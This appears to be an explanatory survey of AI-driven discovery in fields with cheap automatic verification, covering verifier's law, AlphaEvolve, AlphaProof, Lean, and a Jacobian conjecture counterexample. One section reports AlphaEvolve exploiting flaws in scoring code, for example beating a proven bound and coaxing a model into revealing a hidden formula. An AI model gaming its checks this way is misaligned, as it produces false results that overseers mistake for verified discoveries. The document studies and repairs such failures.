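# AI discoveries in fields where answers can be checked cheaply and automatically

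## What is being claimed, and what makes an answer cheap to check

AI systems have contributed new results to mathematics, computer science and software security since about 2023. Most of these systems rely on large language models, which are programs trained on text that can also write code and proofs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Google DeepMind system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. In 2026 the mathematician Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about which polynomial maps have a polynomial inverse. A computer can confirm either result by routine algebra.

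Many of the best-known AI discoveries come from fields where answers can be checked easily and automatically. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) notes in *How much has discovery accelerated?* that biologists, chemists and physicists mostly judge one another's work qualitatively. Where a field does have a single number to measure progress, that number generally comes from problems whose answers are easy to check. Researchers disagree about why the discoveries cluster there. The cause could be a limit on what current AI can do, or only that the builders of these systems found it convenient to work on such problems.

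### Three answers and their tests

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains how automated search works with a puzzle in which the goal is to join as many pairs of 50 points as possible with lines, without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. To check an answer, a program goes through all 1,225 pairs of points and counts the other points that have a line to both. The answer fails if two joined points share such a neighbour, because the three points form a triangle, or if any two points share more than one, because that completes a loop of four lines. The program then counts the lines to get the score. The check takes a fraction of a second, while the number of ways to choose which pairs to join is 2 to the power 1,225.

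A computer can also check a mathematical proof if someone writes it in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step and either accepts or rejects the proof. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and knowledge discovery, treats this as the ideal case, in which the rate of false positives, meaning wrong answers that pass the test, is zero relative to the formal statement. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant.

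The third answer is a diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which Jason Wei (2025) uses in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* as an example of a hypothesis that takes seconds to state and years to test on a general population. Researchers would have to recruit volunteers, keep them on the diet and follow a comparison group over that time.

A *candidate* is a proposed answer that nobody has tested yet, such as a graph, a proof, a molecule or a diet. A *checker* is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate; much of the literature calls it a "verifier" or "evaluator". *Cheap automatic checking* is checking by computer, without human judgement, at a cost low enough to test thousands of candidates. A clinical trial is a checker, but it is neither cheap nor automatic.

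How much computing a test can use depends on how many candidates the method needs and on the research group's budget. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, used millions of samples from a language model and needed a test that finished within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate if many machines share the work. That much computing might be expensive for a university group.

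Passing a test also establishes less than a headline may suggest. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) pairs each kind of AI result with the claim its evidence supports and the stronger claim it does not. A program or proof that passes its checker satisfies the stated constraints, but the checker does not test whether it explains a mechanism or amounts to a broad empirical finding.

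### Verifier's law

The name "verifier's law" comes from Wei's essay. He argues that AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties, which we can use to sort the three examples as follows.

| Property | Graph on 50 points | Formal proof | Diet |
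|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, the rules define it | Yes, once people agree on the formal statement | Partly; researchers must choose an outcome, such as weight or heart disease |
| Fast: a test takes seconds | Yes | Usually | No, years |
| Scalable: many tests can run at once | Yes | Yes | Hardly; each diet needs its own volunteers |
| Low noise: the result tracks real quality | Yes, exact | Yes, relative to the formal statement | No; people differ, and many stray from the diet |
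| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked | Yes, by number of lines | No, a proof passes or fails | In principle, by size of the benefit |

The diet does worst on speed, scale and noise. More money would help with scale, and with noise by allowing larger groups of volunteers, but it would do little to shorten the years of waiting.

The formal proof lacks only the last property, a graded score. Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples yields one, but this works for a collection of exercises and doesn't help with a single open conjecture. When builders can design the score, their choice affects how well the search works. Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. They could have counted the cylinders that touched, but a score based on the distances between cylinders also rewarded near misses, and the search went faster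 and succeeded more often.

Wei's explanation for the law is that neural networks improve through many small adjustments, and a task with all five properties allows many adjustments that each carry a lot of information. His evidence is weaker than this explanation. He observes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties in the table and that AI has solved most of those proposed so far. But he also says that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so this record comes from tasks that people had already selected for being checkable and is little evidence of how AI would do on the rest. The law is also hard to refute, since a defender can always attribute a failure to the task not being "possible to solve". It is better read as a rule of thumb than as a measured relationship.

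The underlying idea is older than language models. In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), Rich Sutton proposed a "Verification Principle", under which an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it correct only where it can check that knowledge itself. Otherwise people have to find and fix the errors, and the system cannot grow beyond what they can monitor. One of his examples was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which verified that a move was good by searching through the positions that followed from it. It could not search to the end of the game, so it relied on a scoring function that people had tuned and that it never assessed. The backgammon program TD-Gammon did assess and improve its own scoring function, which Sutton considered a major strength.

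In a companion note dated a day earlier, Sutton stressed that verifying a piece of knowledge is much harder than writing it down. A robot with a visual chair detector depends on people to tell it which objects are chairs. If the robot also has a routine for sitting and a way to measure whether it has sat down, it can correct the detector itself. That test is physical and may be slow. A robotic laboratory that ran its own experiments could therefore satisfy Sutton's principle without producing an answer in seconds, as Wei requires.

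### Making a check cheaper in advance

Much checking is easy because someone did a lot of work beforehand. A computer can mark a competition problem in mathematics at once if it has an answer key. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* argues that without a key, verifying a short final answer is almost as hard as deriving it. Test suites do the same job for software. Reading a stranger's code for errors is tedious, but running it on a good set of test cases quickly shows whether it does what it should.

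An answer key exists only if someone has already solved the problem, so it is no use for discovery. A checker for an unsolved problem has to test the properties of the answer directly, much as a Sudoku checker tests rows, columns and boxes without a copy of the solution. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has built a collection of unsolved mathematical problems that can be checked this way. According to *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026), the collection grew to 50 problems in July 2026, each with a checking program written for it, and Epoch removed three problems that failed its standards for verification or notability. So even in mathematics people have to build the checker, and for some problems they don't get a good one.

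Outside mathematics, often no one has prepared an automatic checker. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system that writes checkers automatically, notes that most tasks collected from real use come without one. Ready-made checkers can also be wrong. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an AI agent carries out through a computer's command line, the automatically written checkers mainly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the official ones more often accepted wrong ones. For a claimed discovery, accepting a wrong solution is the worse error, because the result is then presented as verified.

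### When checking is the harder part

Checking an answer can be harder than finding one. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one line that prints a word, but no general procedure can decide, for every program someone might submit, whether it halts. People often assume that checking is easier because they think of problems like Sudoku, where it is. These problems belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so they don't show that checking is easier for problems outside that class.

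A sensible reply to this example is that the person who set the task can refuse any program that isn't obviously going to halt and ask for a plainer one. This reply is strong in mathematics and programming, where the person can demand a proof or a simpler design along with the answer. It does not help with the diet, because no way of writing down a diet makes its effect on health obvious.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three language models on both writing and checking solutions to difficult mathematical problems. Each model judged the steps of its own solutions, and human annotators supplied the reference verdicts. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is encouraging, but a model that approved every one of its own steps would score the same on both measures, so only the margin between them reflects any skill at checking.

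### Checking during a search and checking during training

A checker can be used in discovery in two ways, and the difference matters for fields that have no checker of their own. One is to search for an answer to a particular problem. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs, a checker scores them, and the better ones become the starting point for further proposals. The system does not need to do well on any other problem. Wei remarks that fitting a method too closely to one case, which machine-learning researchers normally treat as a fault, is harmless when that case is a valuable unsolved problem.

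Automatic checkers are also used to train the model, before anyone asks it the question of interest. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems and receives a reward whenever an automatic checker accepts its answer. Training then makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that earned rewards. Answer keys are useful here because the practice problems can be ones that people have already solved. *RLVE* (2025) describes environments that generate new practice problems by program, each with a checker that computes the reward.

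*Rethinking Verifiability* treats both AlphaEvolve and model training as searches. AlphaEvolve searches for one solution that passes the check, while training searches for a model whose solutions pass across a set of problems. Developers can combine the two by using a trained model inside a search.

A search needs a checker for the problem that researchers want to solve, while training needs checkers only for the practice problems. After training, people can use the model on a biology question that has no quick test. Whether it does well there depends on *transfer*, which means that training on rewarded tasks also improves performance on tasks that were not rewarded.

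### Two explanations for the clustering

The *limit explanation* is that discoveries cluster in fields with quick, automatic checks because current AI cannot do comparable work without them. Machine-made candidates for hard problems have a low success rate. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is right. If each test takes a second, finding it takes about three hours on average. If each test takes a month, finding it takes more than 800 years, or a very large number of laboratories working at once. On this view, much of what looks like the system's ability comes from the checker. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) similarly argues that in everyday research use, scientists can tell a supported answer from an invented one only by redoing the work, so the limiting factor is now verifying answers rather than generating them.

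Besides the missing test, some proponents see obstacles that a faster assay would not remove. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI systems choose problems badly because they favour what is easy to measure, and that their training texts leave out practical laboratory know-how and records of failed experiments. It adds that training on human preferences narrows the range of ideas a model proposes.

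The *convenience explanation* is that AI discoveries cluster in checkable fields because checkable problems are easier to build for, train on and report, not because of a deeper limit on ability. Novikov and colleagues, who built AlphaEvolve, write that they concentrated on mathematics, computer science and system optimisation because problems there typically permit automated metrics, and that tasks needing manual experiments are out of its scope. That limit applies to one method and leaves open what the same language models could contribute to a laboratory by other means.

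METR lists four possible reasons why discovery has sped up more in some fields than in others: how much people spend on running the models, how difficult the work is for a language model, how much the discoverers disclose, and how good the records are. Spending, disclosure and record-keeping fit the convenience explanation. Difficulty seems to fit the limit explanation, but METR adds that it may result from how much developers spent on training for each field. If so, part of the apparent limit comes from developers' spending decisions.

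If the limit explanation is right, an AI system for mathematics should get much worse without its checker, and training on checkable problems should do little to improve performance on other kinds of work. In biology, materials science and medicine, AI candidates should pass experimental tests no more often than candidates from existing methods, even with strong models and large budgets. AI should succeed in these fields mainly where there is a fast and accurate substitute for the experiment.

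If the convenience explanation is right, we should see useful transfer, and candidates should hold up well in the laboratory once people make the effort to test them. Discoveries in the slow fields would still arrive later and in smaller numbers because the experiments take time, but they should become more frequent as builders put more attention and money into those fields.

Both accounts thus predict few confirmed discoveries so far in fields with slow tests, so counting results by field cannot distinguish them. A more useful comparison is between the share of AI candidates that pass a real experiment and the share of human experts' candidates that pass, given the same number of tests.

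## Program search guided by an automatic score

AlphaEvolve is the best-known example of program search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the highest-scoring programs. It cannot run without a checker to score those programs, so its successes show what language models can do with one. Its failures also help identify what kind of checker language models need.

### One run of AlphaEvolve

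To start a run, a person supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, a starting program and a checker. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, the starting program is typically a naive solution. Novikov and colleagues define the checker as a function that takes a solution and returns one or more numbers, with higher numbers meaning better solutions.

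For the puzzle of joining 50 points without triangles or loops of four lines, the problem statement would give the rules, and the starting program could return a graph with no lines at all. The checker would run the program, test the graph and return the number of lines. The person also marks the parts of the code that the system may change. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It draws one program from its database to improve, and a few others as inspiration.
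2. It writes a prompt containing these programs, their scores and the person's instructions, which can include equations or research papers.
3. The language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of the existing code and its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the checker on the new program.
5. It stores promising programs in the database with their scores.

Novikov and colleagues combined two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered quickly and produced most of the candidates, while the slower, more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced better ideas. To save computing, a user can arrange the tests in order of difficulty, so that only programs that do well on the easier tests go on to the more demanding ones.

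*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied the system to encryption software, explains that AlphaEvolve's database balances scores against variety, for example in the length and complexity of the programs, so the system does not always select the program with the highest score. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve relies on the coding ability of an already trained language model and does not train it on the target problem.

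### Search mode

A programmer could work on the graph puzzle without a language model by hill climbing, which means starting from a random graph, adding or removing one line at a time, and keeping the changes that raise the score. AlphaEvolve uses the same approach, but it changes programs that produce graphs instead of the graphs themselves. Georgiev and colleagues argue that this can help because many of the best mathematical objects are regular enough for a short program to describe, while the messy graphs on which ordinary hill climbing gets stuck often have no short description.

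Program search with a language model is slow, because a call to the model takes far longer than changing one line in a graph. When the score can be computed very quickly, ordinary hill climbing can make up for its crudeness by testing many more graphs.

Georgiev and colleagues dealt with this by using what they call *search mode*, in which every program the model writes is itself a search procedure. The program gets a fixed time from the checker, say 100 seconds, to look for a good graph, and its score is the score of the best graph it finds. One call to the model can therefore set off millions of trials that need no language model. This works only if each trial is extremely fast, because running a million trials in 100 seconds on a single processor leaves a tenth of a millisecond for each.

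Each new program starts from the best graph found so far. The programs that do well may change from ones that search widely at the beginning to ones that make small refinements near the end. A chain of specialised programs that nobody fully understands can produce the final graph, but a checker can test that graph like any other.

The group came up with search mode after a first attempt on a different problem. They had asked AlphaEvolve for a mathematical function directly, so each model call produced only one candidate. To get more out of each call, they had the checker try thousands of fixed variations on every function. This restricted the search to variations they had thought of themselves, and the results were poor.

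The researchers also used a *generalizer mode*, in which AlphaEvolve writes one program for all sizes of a problem and the checker averages the program's scores over many sizes. This is harder, but it can produce a general pattern for mathematicians to study. In this mode, AlphaEvolve found a construction for Nikodym sets, a type of point set in finite geometry. That construction led one of the researchers to a better one and a separate paper.

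### Earlier evolutionary search and FunSearch

Engineers evolved programs and designs long before language models. John Koza's book *Genetic Programming* (1992), which *AgenticEvolve* (2026) cites, described how to breed programs by random mutation and recombination. Koza's group later evolved electrical circuits and scored them with a circuit simulator. NASA engineers used antenna simulations to evolve an antenna that flew on a spacecraft in 2006. Ingo Rechenberg had already applied the approach to a physical object in the 1960s, improving the shape of a jointed plate in a wind tunnel, where each measurement took little time. The well-known successes came mainly where a simulator or a quick measurement could score each design, although this pattern is based on a few famous cases rather than a systematic count.

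Random mutations usually break a program, but a language model can make changes that run and have some reason behind them. Google DeepMind (2025) dates this approach's first new result on an open scientific problem to 2023, when it introduced FunSearch. FunSearch found better rules for packing items into bins and new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line.

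Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Time to test one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines at once |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Program that evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Benefit from a larger model | None | Better results |
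| Quantities it can optimise | One | Several at once |

The longer tests are practical because the search now needs fewer samples. Better models therefore allow each check to take more time and resources, but only up to a point, since few laboratories could run thousands of animal studies for one question.

### What a run costs: the autocorrelation inequality

Georgiev and colleagues measured the effect of computing power and model choice on a problem with a fast checker. It asks for the largest constant C such that every non-negative function f satisfies

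max over t of ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx ≥ C · (∫ f(x) dx)²

where t runs from −1/2 to 1/2 and the integral on the right runs from −1/4 to 1/4. One way to picture this is to let f describe the probabilities of a random number between −1/4 and 1/4. The left side is then the highest point of the probability curve for the sum of two such numbers, and C is the lowest that anyone can push this peak.

Each f gives an upper limit on C. One simple formula gives π/2, about 1.5708, which was once the conjectured answer. Later numerical searches lowered the limit to 1.50992 using step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of small intervals. When the steps have equal width, the curve on the left consists of straight pieces, so a computer can find its peak exactly by checking the points where the pieces meet.

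After the group told AlphaEvolve about an optimisation method from the earlier work, it found search programs that lowered the limit to 1.5032. The improvement was less than half a percent, but Damek Davis later tried a range of other optimisation methods and could not improve on AlphaEvolve's result.

The group tested how the number of parallel threads affected the search's speed, using 2, 5, 10 and 20 threads. It averaged the results across 100 runs with 2 threads and 10 runs with 20. The results were noisy, but runs with 20 threads beat the earlier record much sooner than runs with fewer threads. They also used more model calls in total, which made them more expensive.

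To compare models, the group ran 50 experiments with a cheap model and 20 with a stronger one that cost roughly 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. Providers charge by the token, which is a short piece of text. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but if the calls were of similar length, it still cost between a seventh and a fifteenth as much. The most economical way to beat the published record was to run the cheapest model many times, for a few US dollars in model fees.

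The cheap model did less well on the harder problem of Nikodym sets, where it never reached the most elaborate constructions. The gap between the models in the number of calls also tended to widen as problems got harder. But runs that occasionally used a cheaper model sometimes did better than runs that used only the strongest one, perhaps because the cheaper model's suggestions added variety.

Generating many mediocre guesses makes sense at these prices because testing a guess costs almost nothing. If each test cost thousands of dollars, halving the number of tests would save far more than using a cheaper model. A strong model should therefore matter more in fields with expensive experiments than it did here.

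### The study of 67 problems

The autocorrelation inequality was one of 67 problems that Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner took from the mathematical literature. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight.

The matches need careful interpretation because the set included solved problems, where the known answer could not be improved, and in some of these the language model seemed to recognise the problem and recall the solution. The examples below give a better idea of the range.

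| Problem | Best known result | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (smaller is better) | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Largest flat "sofa" that fits round a corner in a corridor of width 1 | Area 2.2195, proved optimal | Within 0.02% |
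| Longest sequence of +1s and −1s with discrepancy 2, a measure of imbalance | 1,160 | 200, or 380 with a hint |

Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His group needed only a day or two, despite not being expert in many of the areas. AlphaEvolve's advantage was therefore mainly speed and breadth. Mathematicians have since improved on some of the results. On a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and people then raised it to 1.1731 using methods closer to the original human work.

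AlphaEvolve occasionally changed what the mathematicians using it believed. They had assumed a certain answer to a question about the roots of polynomials, and its examples showed that they had overlooked a consequence of one of their own conditions. They then proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician has since proved. Overall, they think AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas for a problem, but is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea.

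For many questions, the method also cannot show that its result is the best possible. It can find an arrangement of 593 spheres, but ruling out 594 takes a proof. For one family of constructions, other AI systems did prove the claimed size, and Lean accepted the proof.

### Why the score has to improve gradually

If a checker gives every wrong answer the same score, the search has no basis for selecting the ones that are closer to being right. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve excels when a problem has a smooth score and sometimes struggles otherwise. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), whose experiments also used AlphaEvolve, found that without a smooth score the search tends to stagnate or exploit loopholes in the checker.

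People can often design a score that improves gradually even when the original question doesn't provide one, as the group did for the touching cylinders. For the touching spheres, they added up how far each pair overlapped, so a slightly smaller overlap gave a slightly better score. Because computer arithmetic rounds numbers, even a good arrangement usually kept a tiny overlap. Once this was small enough, the group could prove that an exact solution existed nearby.

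A score can also improve steadily without ever reaching a solution. In one old problem, the aim is to place a certain number of points in the plane so that no k of them form a convex polygon with k corners. The score was the number of such polygons. For every k up to 8, AlphaEvolve got the number down to one but never to zero. Mathematicians had already proved that zero is impossible for k from 4 to 6. For 7 and 8, nobody knows whether zero is possible, and a score of one doesn't settle the question.

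The group ran into this difficulty whenever they looked for a counterexample to a famous conjecture. To try to refute a conjecture of Erdős and Gyárfás about loops in graphs, they used AlphaEvolve to reduce the number of loops that a counterexample cannot contain. It found no counterexample among graphs of up to 40 points. This could be because the search was weak or because the conjecture is true, and there is no way to tell which from the score.

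### Engineering results and newer systems

Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own computers, where a checker can measure running time or storage directly. The first projects covered job scheduling in data centres, the circuits of Google's AI chips and the programs that train its language models. In a May 2026 post about AlphaEvolve's first year, its team at Google DeepMind reported that Spanner, Google's distributed database, now writes 20% less data to storage for each request. The team also reported that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing caches (small stores of frequently used data), work that had previously taken people months.

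Some of AlphaEvolve's reported results are in the natural sciences. It improved DeepConsensus, a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, and reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. For molecular simulations on a quantum processor, it suggested circuits with a tenth the error of earlier designs. The chemistry software company Schrödinger used it to make its models of the forces between atoms about four times faster. These figures come from Google and its customers, who did not list failed attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

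In each of these scientific cases, AlphaEvolve improved a program or a circuit design. A senior director at PacBio, which makes sequencing instruments, said only that the better data might let researchers find disease-causing mutations. Program search can help a field with slow experiments this way without making the experiments faster.

Google now sells AlphaEvolve, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends it for code that already works but needs to do better on measures the customer specifies. Other groups have built similar open-source tools. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents one that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. Researchers used another, OpenEvolve, to find new bounds on Zarankiewicz numbers, which concern how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without a forbidden pattern.

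The newest systems take different approaches. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports spending $28 to break ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings. Its system is a single Python script that makes one model call per round and keeps only the current best program, without AlphaEvolve's database or distributed computing. *AgenticEvolve*, from October 2026, uses language-model agents that persist throughout the search, designing and running their own experiments. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites two systems from early 2026, K-Search and KernelFoundry, that write fast programs for graphics processors.

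Cheaper and simpler systems have made program search available to more people, but they still need a computer to be able to score the answer. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes an alternative in which an AI agent forms a hypothesis, tests it and uses its diagnosis of the result to choose the next step. The agent has to wait for each result, whereas evolutionary search can easily run many tests at once. The wait could be worthwhile when only a few tests are possible, because the agent may learn more from each one.

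### When programs exploit a flaw in the checker

The loop favours any program with a high score, whatever the reason. If a flaw in the checker gives some wrong answers high scores, programs that happen to use the flaw survive, and later rewrites use it more effectively. In a blog post, a co-author of the 67-problem study, *math discovery at scale*, calls AlphaEvolve "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the code the group wrote to check its answers.

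One problem was to find the fewest triangles a graph can have, given its number of edges. The answer is a curve that plots the smallest possible share of triangles against the share of possible edges present. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already proved what the curve is, so the group could use the problem as a test. They had AlphaEvolve produce 100 graphs, plotted each as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and scored the result by the area underneath, with a smaller area being better.

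AlphaEvolve soon reached an area smaller than the one under Razborov's curve, which is impossible for a correct answer. All 100 graphs were genuine, but the checker had wrongly filled the gaps between them with straight lines. The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two graphs can pass below it, through combinations that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

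Georgiev and colleagues repaired the checker with two facts about graphs. Removing edges never creates a triangle, and adding edges raises the share of triangles at most three times as fast as the share of edges. From each point they therefore drew a flat line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve cannot rise above any of these lines, so the area beneath all of them can't be smaller than the true area. With the new score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

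The group noticed the mistake because they knew the answer. On an open problem, a score slightly better than the record looks like a discovery, and exposing a false positive requires a separate check.

Other exploits had different causes. In the group's first experiment, AlphaEvolve produced functions so irregular that the checker's approximate integration gave them impossibly high scores. On a problem about polygons with equal distances between corners, the checker had to penalise shapes whose corners almost coincided. The group also tried a guessing game in which a cheap language model was given a hidden formula and answered questions about it. The evolved programs eventually phrased their questions so that the model revealed the formula in its reply. Restricting the answers to "yes" and "no" stopped this, although the model still often answered wrongly.

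An exact checker avoids some of these flaws but takes longer to run. For one problem, the group compared a fast checker that rounded its numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. For another, they used a coarse test during the search and a finer version of it on the finished results. *AgenticEvolve* publishes audits of evaluation access with its code, a sensible precaution when agents run their own experiments and might reach the scoring code or test data.

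An error-free checker can still test too few cases. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the group asked AlphaEvolve for a method that worked on square grids of every size, but scored the method only on grids whose side lengths were perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for those grids, but its results on other sizes were uneven.

### How much work people put into the checker

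Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. They expect that an equivalent traditional set-up, without prior knowledge or code, would typically take much longer. A problem about routing in ring-shaped networks took them hours, while earlier work on it had taken weeks. This fits the convenience explanation well, because a team that can prepare a problem in an afternoon can try dozens and report the best results.

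*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, by contrast, reports that subject experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scores that best guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. The two figures probably cover different work, since the few hours were spent preparing one problem and the months include learning from repeated experiments. The four mathematicians also say they improved with practice, and their first attempt failed partly because they had not yet learned how to set up a search.

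Some of AlphaEvolve's apparent ability came from expert users, who gave it guidance as well as a checker. Georgiev and colleagues found that it always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem. In one version of the Nikodym problem, it found only weak constructions until they told it what size was possible. It then improved immediately and eventually reached that size. On a problem about sets of whole numbers whose differences cover a range, it could not beat the record until they gave it code for a known construction.

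The checkers in this study were also unusually easy to write because mathematicians had already defined precisely what counts as a solution. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* describes the fixed code around the evolving program as "immutable mathematics". A biologist using the same loop would first need a program that predicts how an experiment will turn out, and a few hours of careful coding won't produce one if nobody understands the biology well enough.

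## Mathematical proofs checked by machine and by people

Program search can find good constructions, but many questions in mathematics need a proof. In 2026, AI systems produced claimed proofs or disproofs of several famous conjectures. Mathematicians can check these with a proof assistant or by reading them. A check can guide the search for a proof only if it happens before the proof is complete.

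### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Most of the results below involve Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person first defines a number n as even if some whole number k satisfies n = 2k. They then state the theorem that a + b is even whenever a and b are. To prove it, they take the whole numbers k and m for which a = 2k and b = 2m, give k + m as the whole number needed to satisfy the definition for a + b, and use a rule of algebra to show that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).

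People rarely write out every step of a proof in Lean. They use short commands called *tactics*, such as one that simplifies an expression, and Lean expands each tactic into elementary steps. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules, whether it came from a person, a faulty tactic or a language model, and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. An author can skip a step with the keyword "sorry" or assume something extra as an axiom, but a reader can have Lean list every such assumption.

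The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, which can differ subtly from what the mathematician had in mind. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. The formula a − b + b = a, which looks obviously true, is therefore false in Lean when a is the natural number 2 and b is 3. Lean will also accept a proof of a theorem that applies to nothing because its assumptions can't be satisfied.

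Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the proof. A reader commenting on Cook (2026), *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, makes the same distinction but adds that the statement is easier to revise when formal proofs take less work, so the distinction matters less in practice.

### AlphaProof: a checker inside the search

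Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, introduced in 2024, uses Lean at every step of its search. It starts from a formal statement. A neural network proposes tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. Lean runs each tactic and returns either an error or the goals that remain. AlphaProof builds a tree of partial proofs and mostly explores the branches that look promising. If a tactic splits the problem into several cases, AlphaProof must prove them all. The search succeeds when no goals remain.

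Lean gives no graded score for a partial proof, so the network learns from earlier proofs to estimate one. Lean's errors rule out invalid steps immediately.

Google DeepMind needed far more formal problems to train the network than people had written. It used a language model to turn about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. A bad translation did little harm because it was still a precise statement to practise on. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof can also generate many variants and train on them before trying the original again.

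At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to silver-medal level. People had translated the problems by hand into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof depends on Lean for both its training and its search, which fits well with the explanation that AI discoveries are limited by where automatic checking is available.

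### The Jacobian conjecture: hard to find, easy to check

The best example from 2026 of an easily checked answer is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that take a few numbers and return equally many, each calculated by a polynomial. The *Jacobian determinant* of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near a point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the original everywhere.

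Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* traces an early version of the Jacobian conjecture to Ludwig Kraus in 1884 and its current form to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939. Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* recounts that many mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, claimed proofs, and that others found subtle errors in each one.

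In July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted this map on social media:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Confirming that it refutes the conjecture takes two calculations. The first is the determinant of a 3 × 3 grid of expressions, which describe how each of the three formulas changes with x, y and z. The determinant is easy to calculate when x, y and z are all zero, where it equals −2. The conjecture requires the same value everywhere, so all terms containing x, y or z have to cancel when the determinant is multiplied out, and they do. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, calls this a tedious but simple calculus exercise.

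The second calculation shows that two different points have the same output. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), because nearly every term vanishes. For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to both points at once, which no function can do.

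Finding the map was much harder than this arithmetic suggests. Monash Lens notes that maps that merge points are easy to write down, and so are maps with a constant determinant. The hard part was getting both properties in one map.

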